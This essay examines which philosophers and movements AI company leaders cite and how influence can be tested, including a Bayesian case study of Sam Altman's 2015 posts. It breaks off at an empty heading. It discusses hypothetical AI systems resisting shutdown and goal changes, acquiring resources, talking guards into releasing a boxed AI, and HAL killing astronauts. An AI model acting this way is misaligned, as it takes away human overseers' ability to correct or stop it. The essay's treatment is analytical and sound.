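# Which philosophers and movements AI company leaders cite, and what this shows about their statements on AI risk

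## The companies, the thinkers and the idea that AI could end humanity

Several people who run the companies building the most advanced artificial intelligence have said publicly that the technology could end humanity, and some have named philosophers, essayists or movements when saying so. A popular explanation is that a small circle of thinkers, most of them connected with a philanthropic movement known as effective altruism, taught the industry to talk about extinction. That may be true of some leaders and not others, and it explains only where the belief came from. People often confuse this with whether a leader sincerely holds the belief, which depends on character and incentives, and whether the belief is true, which depends on what future machines will do. A belief learned from a poor source can still be true, and a leader who repeats it for commercial reasons may still hold it sincerely.

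Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg founded DeepMind in 2010 with Mustafa Suleyman. Google bought the company in 2014. Hassabis heads what is now Google DeepMind, and Legg is its chief AGI scientist. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people do. Sam Altman and Elon Musk were among the founders of OpenAI in 2015. Altman became its chief executive. Musk left in 2018 and started xAI in 2023. Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI, co-founded Anthropic in 2021. Companies like these, which train the most capable models, are called frontier developers.

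In 2015, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", according to *The 'Oppenheimer Moment' That Looms Over Today's AI Leaders* (Pillay, 2025). In February 2025, Musk put the chance of human "annihilation" by AI at 20%. But Sundar Pichai of Google said that same month that the biggest risk could be missing out, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was not at all worried about AGI arriving quickly.

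The best-known joint declaration is the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, from 30 May 2023. Its signatories hold that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Legg all signed, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern neural networks. The New York Times reported more than 350 signatories in *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn*. The Center noted in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) that Meta's leaders had not signed. The statement contains no argument or probability, so its signatories could have reached this belief for almost any reason. Extinction is the plainest case of what philosophers call an existential risk, a term that also covers any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's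 potential, such as a worldwide tyranny that never ends.

### From Butler to MacAskill

The worry that AI could end humanity is much older than the AI companies. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, starts a timeline in 1863, when the novelist Samuel Butler warned that machines would one day "hold the real supremacy over the world" and recommended destroying every one of them. In 1951, Alan Turing expected machines to take control at some stage. Muehlhauser concludes that the ideas grew gradually, passing from person to person over many decades, rather than coming from a few great men. This conclusion carries some extra weight because in 2012 Muehlhauser ran the institute co-founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the obvious candidates for such a great man.

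I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken German codes with Turing during the war, explained how machines could overtake humans. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human minds far behind. Good was hopeful about this. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that "the survival of man" depends on building such a machine early. People still quote Good's line that it would be the last invention humans need ever make. Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that they tend to leave off Good's condition that the machine be docile enough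 to tell us how to keep it under control. Barrat also found an autobiographical note from 1998 in which Good, by then in his eighties, suspected that "survival" should read "extinction".

Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the fear to a wide readership in *Wired* magazine. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, grouped robotics with genetic engineering and nanotechnology because all three could yield things that copy themselves, so that one accident or one malicious person might do enormous damage. Joy's remedy was "relinquishment", meaning that people should give up some lines of research altogether. (Amodei has since responded to the essay in print.)

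Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer and co-founder of what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, turned the worry into a research problem: how to give a machine goals that people would be glad of. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, traces to a Yudkowsky text of 2001 the habit of sorting future superintelligences into friendly and hostile ones. (A superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field.)

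The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any sufficiently powerful AI would end up with the same few intermediate aims, including staying switched on. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, developed this into a more careful pair of theses in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He credits Omohundro's "two pioneering papers" in a footnote and quotes Yudkowsky on the mistake of expecting alien minds to have human desires. Bostrom then made the theses central to *Superintelligence* (2014), the book that spread the argument well beyond specialists.

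Toby Ord and William MacAskill, two more Oxford philosophers, argued for treating humanity's survival as a moral priority for the sake of everyone who might live later. Ord made the case in *The Precipice* (2020) and MacAskill in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). They contributed less about machines, though Ord ranked AI as the leading existential risk of this century.

### Why a chess machine might stop you unplugging it

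Omohundro argued that very different final goals give an agent the same intermediate aims, an idea now called instrumental convergence. He explained it at a conference in Memphis in March 2008 with a chess-playing robot, an example he liked because chess seems harmless. The transcript appeared as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), and *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) is a shorter version of the argument.

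A machine whose only goal was to play good chess would compare the actions open to it and pick the one it predicted would lead to the most good chess. If one action let an engineer switch it off and another prevented this, it would prevent the shutdown, because it could play no chess while switched off. It would not need feelings or a programmed fear of death to do this.

The same comparison applies to other actions. Acquiring processors scores well because more processors mean better chess. Stopping an engineer from changing the goal from chess to draughts also scores well, because the change would lead to less chess. The comparisons mostly come out the same way if the goal is curing cancer or, in Bostrom's example, counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. This is a problem for humans because they hold the off switch and own the processors.

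Omohundro allowed for exceptions, such as a machine whose goal is to turn itself off, and concluded that people should design goals carefully, not that they should refuse to build autonomous systems. According to Bostrom's other thesis, the orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, since by intelligence he means skill at finding means to ends. A machine whose goal is to count sand would therefore not necessarily come to see the task as pointless, however intelligent it was.

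In June 2026 the philosopher David Thorstad challenged this reasoning in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. The paper separates three easily confused claims. The first is that power would help with many goals, the second is that many agents would therefore pursue it, and the third, which is much stronger, is that they would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Only the third claim yields an existential catastrophe. Money would help with many of Thorstad's own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

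The chess machine lacks such scruples only because the example gives it a single goal. *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014), a commentary on the book, had already noted that Bostrom's replies to critics of the orthogonality thesis appeal to the possibility of final goals that are both stable and overwhelming. Much therefore depends on whether real systems will have such goals. Thorstad doubts that systems trained on vast amounts of human writing will. He told the language model GPT-4o to suppose that its sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give every living human tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is decent evidence that the model understood the moral point, but weaker evidence about what a model will do when it acts for hours on its own, which is the case that worries people.

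Some theorists have tried to replace the stories with proofs. Alexander Turner and colleagues published the best-known result in 2021, and it rests on a kind of counting. In a simple example, an agent can either shut down, which leaves it in one state for ever, or enter a room and settle in either of two states there. If three different rewards are assigned to the three states at random, the biggest reward is in the room two times out of three, so an agent that cares about where it ends up will usually do better by staying on. With *n* states in the room, the probability is *n*/(*n* + 1), which approaches 1 as *n* grows.

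Thorstad replies by doing the same thing to the off switch. He replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless ones (counting sheep, for instance) that the agent can never leave. The count now favours what is in effect a shutdown. Either this trick works and the danger has an easy fix, or a clever agent would see through it, in which case counting states was never a good guide to behaviour. A simpler problem is that counting possible goals is little help in predicting which goals training produces. Thorstad concludes that the leading arguments for catastrophic power-seeking fail to establish it, but he does not claim to have shown that AI is safe.

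### Why longtermists set extinction apart

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. It is a claim about what matters morally, whereas instrumental convergence is a claim about what machines would do, and its central argument is not about machines. In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. He supposed that most people would see the greater difference between peace and the 99% war. Parfit thought the step from 99% to 100% was far worse, because survivors could rebuild, whereas extinction would also end everything that might have followed.

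Suppose, using made-up numbers, that 8 billion people are alive today and another 10 trillion will live if humanity survives. A disaster that kills 99% of people kills 7.92 billion, but if the survivors recover, the 10 trillion can still live. Extinction kills only 80 million more people directly, but it also prevents the 10 trillion from ever living. On these figures, cutting the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points saves 10 billion lives in expectation, more than the number of people alive today.

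Every input is open to dispute. Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, object that the probabilities are experts' personal judgements, not measured frequencies like that of a coin landing heads. They also object that a large enough future outweighs human rights and every other present concern. Some philosophers deny that it is a loss when possible people never come to exist, so they would leave the 10 trillion out of the calculation.

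But a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people now alive amounts to 80 million expected deaths, and people can worry about that without a theory of future generations. So someone can fear AI without being a longtermist, and a longtermist who finds Thorstad persuasive can worry about engineered pandemics instead.

Salvador Pueyo, an ecologist in Barcelona, shares the fear of superintelligence but not the philosophy. He supposes that engineers align superintelligence with the market. Competition then favours the firms that keep the most earnings, which pushes down wages and eventually payments to owners, until the economy has little use for people, including the rich. He proposes degrowth, a smaller economy with more sharing. Pueyo cites Bostrom repeatedly, so he took the subject from the existing literature, but he did not adopt its ethics, and a company leader could also take up the subject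 without them.

### The movements and the people they share

These movements are distinct, though outsiders often use their names interchangeably. Effective altruism, or EA, uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. Ord and MacAskill named it in 2011, and accounts of its origins usually start with Peter Singer's 1972 argument about global poverty. Many effective altruists give to health charities and take little interest in AI. Longtermism is a view that some effective altruists hold. The rationalist community is the network around Yudkowsky's writings and the site LessWrong. Its members try to reason better and have discussed AI risk since the 2000s. Transhumanists hope to use technology to overcome ageing, disease and the limits of human intelligence, and many see AGI as the way to do so. Accelerationists want AI developed as fast as possible and often openly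 oppose effective altruism.

Where the movements overlap, it is largely because the same people turn up in several of them. Bostrom and Yudkowsky both belonged to the Extropians' mailing list, a transhumanist forum that began in 1991. Bostrom went on to co-found the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and, in 2005, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which became Ord's academic home. Crary (2026), in *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*, goes further. Alice Crary, a philosopher hostile to the whole tradition, holds that longtermism came before effective altruism and not after it. The dates bear her out in part, since Bostrom published a utilitarian case for putting existential risk first in 2003. Her link to Ord is thinner. Ord was active on one of Yudkowsky's blogs by 2009 and so, Crary writes, "would have been aware" of rationalist routes to effective altruism.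 That is an inference about a reader, and a reasonable one, but it does not record anybody's influence on anybody. (The movements and the companies also share donors and staff.)

"Doomer" also has more than one meaning. Critics mostly use it for someone who thinks AI catastrophe is near certain, which fits Yudkowsky. Crary applies it to anyone who thinks builders must take care to avoid a lethal AGI, and says that most AI leaders were doomers in this sense until recently. Musk, whose estimate is 20%, is a doomer by Crary's definition but not by the narrower one.

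In 2024 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres proposed the umbrella term TESCREAL. It stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism (the expectation that self-improving AI will soon transform the world), cosmism (roughly, the hope of spreading through space and merging with technology), rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that these movements form one bundle, that it has roots in twentieth-century eugenics, and that its promise of utopia drives the race to AGI. The mailing list and the Oxford institute support the claim that the groups share members.

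The usual objection to the term TESCREAL is that it merges groups that disagree, most sharply about AI. Yudkowsky has urged governments to halt AI research and to destroy rogue data centres by airstrike if necessary. Many transhumanists want advanced AI built soon, and an effective altruist who donates mosquito nets may have no opinion about it. The label is also too broad for tracing a particular leader's beliefs. Knowing that Musk fits somewhere under TESCREAL would not show whether he got his fear of AI from Bostrom, Yudkowsky or a science fiction novel he read as a boy.

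## What a citation can mean, and how influence is tested

Suppose the head of an AI company writes that a sufficiently capable machine might resist shutdown, and names Bostrom in the same paragraph. The executive may have got the idea from Bostrom, as most readers will conclude, but people also name a thinker to impress readers or to hire the thinker's admirers, and they can do either without having read the thinker's work. A missing citation is hard to interpret too, since people sometimes leave out a source that taught them a great deal because naming it would embarrass them.

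### Five reasons for naming a thinker

The possible reasons lead to different expectations about where and when a name should appear.

| Reason | Where the name should appear | When it should appear |
|---|---|---|
| Recording a debt | In private notes as well as publications, next to a specific argument | From about the time the leader took up the idea, even if the thinker later falls out of favour |
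| Borrowing authority | In public texts, next to the claims readers are likeliest to doubt | Once the thinker is eminent |
| Recruiting admirers | In job advertisements, and in talks and forums that the admirers follow | While the company needs those people |
| Persuading outsiders | In speeches, newspapers and hearings, with different names for different audiences | When a law or a public controversy is at stake |
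| Marking distance | In interviews and replies to critics, with a disagreement attached | After a scandal, or when the association starts to cost something |

The most useful comparison is between public and private texts. An executive who named an obscure blogger in a private notebook, years before anyone asked about AI risk, would gain no authority or recruits by it, so the most likely explanation is that the blogger influenced the executive. Emails are weaker evidence because they are written for a reader. For example, praise for Yudkowsky in an email to one of his followers could be the start of a job offer. An executive who quotes Einstein to a parliamentary committee has probably picked a name the committee will respect, and might omit the real source for the same reason if it is a blog the committee would find odd.

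Some names are hardly citations at all. Harris (2022), in *The History of AI Rights Research*, searched the text of 270 academic publications on whether AI systems could deserve moral consideration. "Asimov" turned up in 71 of them and "Terminator" in 18. Harris thinks that films such as *The Terminator* usually serve as reference points that readers will recognise. Nobody would infer that 18 scholars had learned their ethics from Arnold Schwarzenegger. (Harris did not check the individual hits, so even these counts are rough.)

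### What scholars report about their own citations

Most research on why people cite concerns academics. The sociologist Robert Merton saw citation as the way scientists acknowledge their intellectual debts. Nigel Gilbert argued instead, in "Referencing as Persuasion" (1977), that scientists cite papers their colleagues already respect to convince them that a result is sound and important. On this view, a reference list is better evidence of the intended audience than of what the author learned.

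Later researchers made this into a distinction between substantive citations, which record an influence, and rhetorical ones, which help to persuade. According to *Do "bad" citations have "good" effects?* (2023), a paper is likely to become more useful for persuasion as more people cite it, so a much-cited work will attract citations from people it never influenced. *How and Why do Researchers Reference Data?* (2023) describes how authors cite a well-known work as a "concept marker", or shorthand for a whole subject. They can borrow its authority by agreeing with it or by criticising it. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* could easily serve as such a marker for AI risk, so even someone who criticises it might be borrowing some of its authority.

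*A Probe into Causes of Non-citation Based on Survey Data* (2015) reports a survey of just under 200 researchers. 46% said they chose papers to cite because the authors were popular, and 26% because they wanted to stay on good terms with people in their field. 11% said they had copied references from someone else's list without reading them, a figure that is probably too low because this is embarrassing to admit.

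*Status drives how we cite* (Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues, 2020) reports a much larger survey that measured influence directly. The team emailed 63,049 researchers who had published papers in 2015 and asked each about two references in one paper. Of these, 9,380 rated a total of 17,154 references on a scale from 1 (the paper would have been very similar without the reference) to 5 (the reference motivated the entire project). They gave 54% of the references a 1 or a 2, meaning that these works had little or no influence on the research.

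The authors had discovered about 58% of their references before the project began or in its early stages. The references they found while drafting the paper scored about one point lower for influence than those they already knew, and they were less familiar with the contents. This makes sense, because a work that someone finds after making the main decisions can only help to justify them. So when a company leader first read a work matters more than when they cited it.

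The survey also gives some reason to doubt that famous names are cited for show. The estimated chance that a reference had a major influence was 6% for a paper with one citation and 21% for a paper with 10,000. In an experiment within the survey, Teplitskiy and colleagues showed a random 15% of respondents how often other people had cited the work they were rating. Seeing a low count made respondents think less of the work, even though they had already cited it. So authority and influence are partly linked, because people take an idea more seriously, and may learn more from it, when its author is eminent.

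The true share of low-influence citations may be somewhat lower than 54%. The researchers sampled equally from every level of citation count, so obscure papers, which had less influence, were more common in the sample than in real reference lists. The second reference in each pair was more often a well-known one, which partly offsets this. The figure is also uncertain because only about 15% of those emailed finished the survey, and people can forget or misjudge what influenced them.

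It is also unclear how well this applies to executives. Academics have to fill a reference list, whereas a chief executive can publish an essay that names nobody. A name in an executive's essay is therefore more deliberate than the average academic reference, but it may have been chosen for publicity. I take the survey as a warning against treating a bare mention as proof of influence, not as an estimate that 54% of executives' citations are empty.

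### Skinner's conditions, and the case of Hobbes and Locke

Historians of philosophy have argued about influence for much longer, usually without being able to ask the people involved. Quentin Skinner, a historian of political thought, set out a demanding standard in *Meaning and understanding in the history of ideas* (1969). To say that an earlier writer A influenced a later writer B, a historian should show three things:

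1. The doctrines of A and B are really similar, and do not merely share some words.
2. B could not have found the doctrine in any writer other than A.
3. The similarity is very unlikely to be a coincidence, which means ruling out that B thought of it independently.

Skinner was reacting to historians who too readily found "anticipations" of later ideas in earlier writers. Some had debated whether Marsilius of Padua, who wrote in the fourteenth century, held the doctrine of the separation of powers, although the debate that gave the doctrine its meaning began a couple of centuries after his death. It would be the same mistake to read Samuel Butler's 1863 warning as a contribution to the discussion of instrumental convergence, which began long after he wrote.

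The usual reply is that almost no real case could meet Skinner's conditions. Skinner himself conceded that it would be very difficult to rule out independent invention. In the case of AI risk, the requirement that there be no other source is already impossible to meet. An executive who said in 2016 that a machine with a harmless goal might resist shutdown could have learned this from Omohundro, from Bostrom, from Yudkowsky's blog posts or from a friend who had read one of them. Applied strictly, the conditions would imply that none of these writers influenced anybody, which is absurd given how many people discuss their arguments.

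A writer's silence about a book can also be poor evidence that he did not know it, as Skinner's own example shows. Skinner held that Thomas Hobbes's alleged influence on John Locke failed the test, and Locke never explicitly discussed Hobbes in his writings. But in 2021 the historian Felix Waldmann published a lost memoir by James Tyrrell, one of Locke's oldest friends, who remembered Locke as an avid reader of Hobbes's *Leviathan* at university.

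The memoir was enough to establish that Locke had read Hobbes, but scholars who accept it still disagree about how Hobbes influenced him. *Hobbes and Locke* (Stanton and Stuart-Buttle, 2024) describes how followers of the philosopher Leo Strauss seized on the memoir as proof that Locke had hidden Hobbes's large influence on him. Jeffrey Collins thinks Hobbes first attracted Locke and later repelled him, so that Locke developed his account of religious conscience partly against Hobbes. James Harris finds that Locke had very little interest in Hobbes's questions about sovereignty. A companion essay, *Hobbes, Locke, and the Christian Commonwealth* (Stanton and Stuart-Buttle, 2024), interprets Locke's silence about Hobbes as a deliberate policy of not engaging with him, rather than ignorance or concealment. Similarly, if a chief executive's emails showed that he had read Bostrom, scholars could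 still disagree about how Bostrom influenced him.

### Four tests for a clue

A more practical approach is to drop the demand for proof and ask how much each clue is worth. Political scientists do this in process tracing, which *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) defines as the systematic examination of diagnostic evidence in light of an investigator's hypotheses. The evidence usually forms a sequence in time, and investigators have to describe events well before they can explain them. Nina Tannenwald, for instance, argued that a taboo explains why the United States did not use nuclear weapons again after 1945. She first had to establish that people had reacted with horror and how widespread the reaction was. Similarly, anyone tracing a leader's fear of AI has to establish what the leader feared and when the fear began.

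Collier sorts clues into four tests, which are easiest to follow with a single hypothesis, such as the claim that an executive first learned to fear AI from reading *Superintelligence* (2014).

If an executive owns a copy of a book, that is **straw-in-the-wind** evidence that the book influenced them. It makes the hypothesis slightly more likely, but many people own books they have not read.

The hypothesis must pass a **hoop test** to survive. If a letter from 2009 contains the same fear, fully worked out, the fear cannot have begun with the book. If the earliest trace is from 2015, the hypothesis survives, but so do many others, because newspapers were widely reporting the fear by then.

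A **smoking gun** would be an email in which the executive tells a spouse, "I finished Bostrom last night and I've changed my mind about AI." This is strong evidence that the book influenced the executive. Its absence would mean little, because most people who change their minds over a book never write such an email.

A single piece of evidence is **doubly decisive** if it both confirms the hypothesis and eliminates its rivals. An example would be a complete diary that records no worry before the book, a great deal afterwards, and no other source of worry in between. BetterEvaluation, an online guide to assessing programmes and policies, notes that such evidence is rarely available.

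The boundaries between the tests depend on background knowledge. If the email went to Bostrom instead of a spouse, it might be flattery, which would move it from a smoking gun towards a straw in the wind. In a 2019 addendum, Collier follows work by Sherry Zaks in adding that rival explanations do not always exclude each other. An executive may have learned a great deal from Bostrom and also mention him because it helps with hiring, so proving the hiring motive would not disprove the influence.

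TASO's *Process tracing briefing*, written for researchers in higher education, warns against "just so" stories that explain away missing evidence. If an executive never mentions Bostrom, for example, an investigator can claim that this proves how carefully the executive hid Bostrom's influence. The more an investigator changes a hypothesis, the more important it is to find new predictions and test them. If the executive did hide the influence, Bostrom's name should appear in private papers or early drafts. If a thorough search of those also finds nothing, the absence of his name begins to count as evidence against the influence.

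### Putting numbers on a clue

The four tests are really regions on a scale, and probability theory supplies the scale. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a clue is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is:

likelihood ratio = P(clue, if the leader learned it from the book) ÷ P(clue, if not)

Bayes' rule then gives the effect of the clue on the odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

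Prior odds are the odds before seeing the clue, and posterior odds are the odds after. The four tests look like this with made-up probabilities.

| Test | Chance of the clue if the hypothesis is true | Chance if it is false | Ratio if the clue turns up | Ratio if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Hoop | 99% | 50% | 2 | 0.02 |
| Smoking gun | 20% | 1% | 20 | 0.8 |
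| Doubly decisive | 99% | 1% | 99 | 0.01 |

A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. Failing a hoop test divides the odds by 50, while passing it only doubles them. Smoking-gun evidence raises the odds a lot if it is found, but its absence lowers them only slightly.

For a worked case, suppose an executive gives a talk about AI risk and uses Bostrom's example of a machine that counts the grains of sand on Boracay. Say there is a 30% chance of this if the executive learned the argument from Bostrom's own writing, and a 5% chance if not, since the example also circulates second-hand. The ratio is 6. Someone who began by thinking there was a 20% chance of a direct debt, which is odds of 1 to 4, would calculate:

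1/4 × 6 = 6/4, or odds of 3 to 2, which is a probability of 60%.

Someone who began at 50% would end at 86%. They would still disagree about the executive, but they could agree that the talk was worth a factor of 6, and that is often the more useful thing to argue about. (Altman's 2015 post on machine intelligence is a real case that suits this treatment.)

Now suppose the executive gives the same talk at three conferences. It is tempting to multiply by 6 three times, which gives a ratio of 216, odds of 54 to 1 and a probability of 98%. This is badly wrong. A speaker who has made a slide about Boracay will probably use it again, wherever the example came from, so the second and third talks are almost as likely on either hypothesis. The correct calculation for two clues is:

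combined ratio = ratio for the first clue × ratio for the second clue, *given the first*

If the second ratio is close to 1 once the first clue is known, the combined ratio stays close to 6 and the probability close to 60%. Clues about company leaders very often depend on one another in this way. Three newspapers may repeat one interview. A leader's friendship with a philosopher, donation to the philosopher's institute and praise for the philosopher's book may all result from one dinner. Such related clues can still add some evidence, but much less than three independent ones would.

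The formula does not supply the probabilities, and nobody has data on how often executives mention Boracay. It is useful mainly because an investigator who applies it has to ask how probable the clue would be if the favoured hypothesis were false, a question people tend to skip when they are pleased with a discovery.

### What software can detect

AI company leaders have published so much that it would help to trace their influences by computer. *Tracing the Genealogies of Ideas with Large Language Model Embeddings* (Li, 2024) compares several methods, which measure different things. Text-reuse programs find passages that two documents share nearly word for word, so they detect quotations very reliably but miss most paraphrases. Topic models treat a document as a mixture of subjects, each with its typical vocabulary, and show how the mixture shifts over time. Such a shift may come from a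 change in society rather than from anyone's influence. Word embeddings can show that a word such as "justice" is changing meaning, but not who caused the change.

Researchers also use topic models to measure novelty. A document's *novelty* is how much its mixture of topics differs, on average, from those of documents in a window of time before it. Its *transience* is the same measure for an equal window afterwards, and its *resonance* is novelty minus transience. A paper with high resonance resembles later papers more than earlier ones. *Innovation and Word Usage Patterns in Machine Learning* (2023) applied these measures to machine-learning research and found that novelty and transience rose together almost one for one. Later papers did not take up most new mixtures of topics, and there was no systematic link between novelty and resonance.

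Resonance measures resemblance, so a text can score well without having influenced later ones. If a new kind of chip makes a technique practical, the first paper on the technique will score well even if all the later authors took it up because of the chip and not the paper. Document influence models have the same limitation. They score a text by how well its wording predicts later changes in its field's vocabulary, and a text can predict a change that it did nothing to cause.

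Li's own method compares sentences by using a language model to turn each one into a long list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The program measures the similarity of two lists by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Li compared sentences from Darwin's books with a corpus of roughly 150,000 nineteenth-century works, and treated scores above 0.95 as direct quotation, above 0.90 as probable paraphrase and above 0.85 as speculative.

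The results were mostly sensible. Books by people who had corresponded with Darwin contained more matches than other books, and books on biology and geology contained more than books on chemistry. For comparison, Li also tested two unrelated books published in the same year as *On the Origin of Species*, one of them about the form of the horse. But Darwin's correspondents often wrote about the same animals he did, so some of their extra matches may come from the shared subject rather than Darwin's influence.

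Li's sample matches illustrate what the scores can show. One pair, scored at 0.97, is two versions of a sentence about tiny larvae destroying thousands of acres of pine trees. The second version credits it to an ornithologist named Wilson, so two books that contain it could each have taken it from Wilson rather than from each other. Another pair, scored at 0.85, matches a sentence from George Eliot's *Middlemarch* with one of Darwin's, largely because both describe an entangled web. Eliot did read Darwin, but one shared metaphor would be weak evidence that she had.

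So when a text closely resembles an earlier one, the later writer may have read the earlier text or heard the idea from somebody who had. Both writers may also have read a third, reacted to the same event, or thought of the idea separately. A text-matching program whose corpus included Bostrom but not Omohundro would return Bostrom as the closest match for an idea that Bostrom credited to Omohundro. Independent invention is also plausible in this field, since Harris found that researchers on the moral standing of AI often seemed unaware of others with overlapping interests. One of them, who had missed several relevant bodies of work, called the ethics of robot servitude "strangely neglected" in 2007.

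Software is therefore best used to find passages for a person to read. A shared mistake or odd phrase is far stronger evidence of influence than general similarity, because two writers are unlikely to produce it independently.

### Where a belief came from and whether it is true

Knowing exactly where a belief came from would not show whether the leader holds it. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, the historian Lewis Namier regarded political thought as "cant", a justification that politicians produce after taking a position for other reasons. The political theorist John Keane notes in *More Theses on the Philosophy of History* that professed principles may be genuine motives or rationalisations. Actions that involve personal sacrifice are usually better evidence of sincerity than citations.

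To judge a belief true or false merely from its origin is to commit what philosophers call the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Daydreams are not a reliable source of chemistry, but later experiments confirmed the ring structure. Similarly, if Gebru and Torres are right that transhumanism has roots in eugenics, that may be a good reason to distrust some of its ambitions, but it has no bearing on whether a machine would resist shutdown. It is the same mistake to accept a forecast because a distinguished Oxford philosopher made it.

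The origin of a belief does matter when the belief is offered as evidence. If ten company leaders say that AI could cause extinction, but all ten took the idea from one book and never examined it, their agreement adds almost no evidence beyond the book itself. It would add a good deal more if they had tested the book's argument against the systems they were building.

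## What leaders cite in their published writing

Sam Altman's plainest citation of a philosopher is in a blog post from early 2015, some months before he helped to found OpenAI. The post was the first of two about what he called superhuman machine intelligence. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, Altman (2015) explained that such a machine would not have to be evil to kill everyone. It might not care about people while it pursued some other goal, and most goals "could make use of resources currently being used by humans". He compared this to how we wash our hands without wishing the bacteria any harm. In brackets in the next paragraph, he recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published the previous summer, as "the best thing I've seen on this topic".

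This is instrumental convergence in everyday language. Altman also noted that survival would be a useful subgoal for many of the targets a programmer might set. But he did not use Bostrom's technical terms or his example of a machine that turns the world into paperclips. He wrote about "fitness functions", the quantities that programs try to maximise, and recalled learning as a student in Stanford's AI lab that programs often maximise them in unexpected ways. He also discussed evolution and the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens, and suggested that intelligent animals might always build machines that wipe them out and then hide. His point about indifference is as close to Yudkowsky as to Bostrom, since Yudkowsky had written in 2008 that an AI need neither love nor hate you to have another use for your atoms.

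In the second post, Altman asked governments to regulate the technology. He cited Isaac Asimov's "zeroth law", a rule from the robot novels against harming humanity, and wanted the first superhuman machine to obey it, though he admitted that nobody knew how to program it. He expected humans to be the weak link in any attempt to contain such a machine, and pointed readers to the "AI-in-a-box thought experiments" without crediting anyone for them. Yudkowsky had made these experiments famous in the early 2000s by playing a captive AI over a text chat and persuading some of his human guards to let him out.

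### Did Altman get the argument from Bostrom?

Likelihood ratios can help here. Suppose Altman learned the argument mainly by one of four routes: Bostrom's book, conversations with peers, science fiction, or his own study of AI. Three clues in the first post bear on the question:

- He praised the book right beside the argument.
- The argument is about an indifferent machine that needs resources, not a malicious robot.
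- He explained it through fitness functions, evolution and Stanford, and not in Bostrom's terms.

The table gives each route a starting probability, then the chance of seeing each clue if that route is the right one. All the numbers are illustrative. The chance of each clue takes the clues to its left as given, so that the same evidence does not count twice.

| Main route | Starting probability | Praise for the book | Indifferent machine | Own wording | Score | Final probability |
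|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's book | 30% | 60% | 80% | 30% | 0.0432 | 54% |
| Peers | 40% | 30% | 70% | 40% | 0.0336 | 42% |
| Science fiction | 10% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 0.0006 | 1% |
| Own studies | 20% | 10% | 20% | 80% | 0.0032 | 4% |

The score is the product of the four percentages before it. For the book, that is 0.30 × 0.60 × 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.0432. The four scores add up to 0.0806, and 0.0432 ÷ 0.0806 is 54%. (The final column adds up to 101% because of rounding.)

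Leaving aside the starting probabilities, the combined clues are 24 times as likely if Altman learned the argument from Bostrom's book as if he learned it from fiction, 9 times as likely as if he worked it out from his own studies, and only 1.7 times as likely as if he learned it from peers. A friend who explained the danger to Altman in the winter of 2014 could easily have told him to read Bostrom, so even warm praise for the book is only weak evidence that he learned the argument there rather than from peers.

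Other reasonable numbers give quite different answers about the book:

| Change to the numbers | Book | Peers | Fiction | Own studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 42% | 1% | 4% |
| Learning from peers would lead to the praise 60% of the time | 38% | 59% | 1% | 3% |
| Learning from peers would lead to the praise 10% of the time | 74% | 19% | 1% | 5% |
| Start with the book at 10% and peers at 60% | 21% | 73% | 1% | 5% |
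| Start with the book at 50% and peers at 20% | 78% | 18% | 1% | 3% |
| Fiction or his own studies would produce this argument 60% of the time | 49% | 38% | 2% | 11% |

The probability that Altman learned the argument from Bostrom's book ranges from 21% to 78%, so this post can't establish whether he got it from the book or from peers. The probability that he learned it from one of the two stays between 87% and 97%. His peers had probably learned it from the same small literature by Omohundro, Yudkowsky and Bostrom, so his debt to that literature is much more certain than his debt to the book.

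The last row allows for the fact that fiction sometimes contains the same argument. In the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the computer HAL kills astronauts who plan to disconnect it, because it thinks they would endanger the mission. Altman may also have used several routes at once. He called the book the best thing he had seen on the topic, so he had presumably seen others. (His emails from that year, and the people who read his drafts, are further evidence.)

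### Altman after 2015

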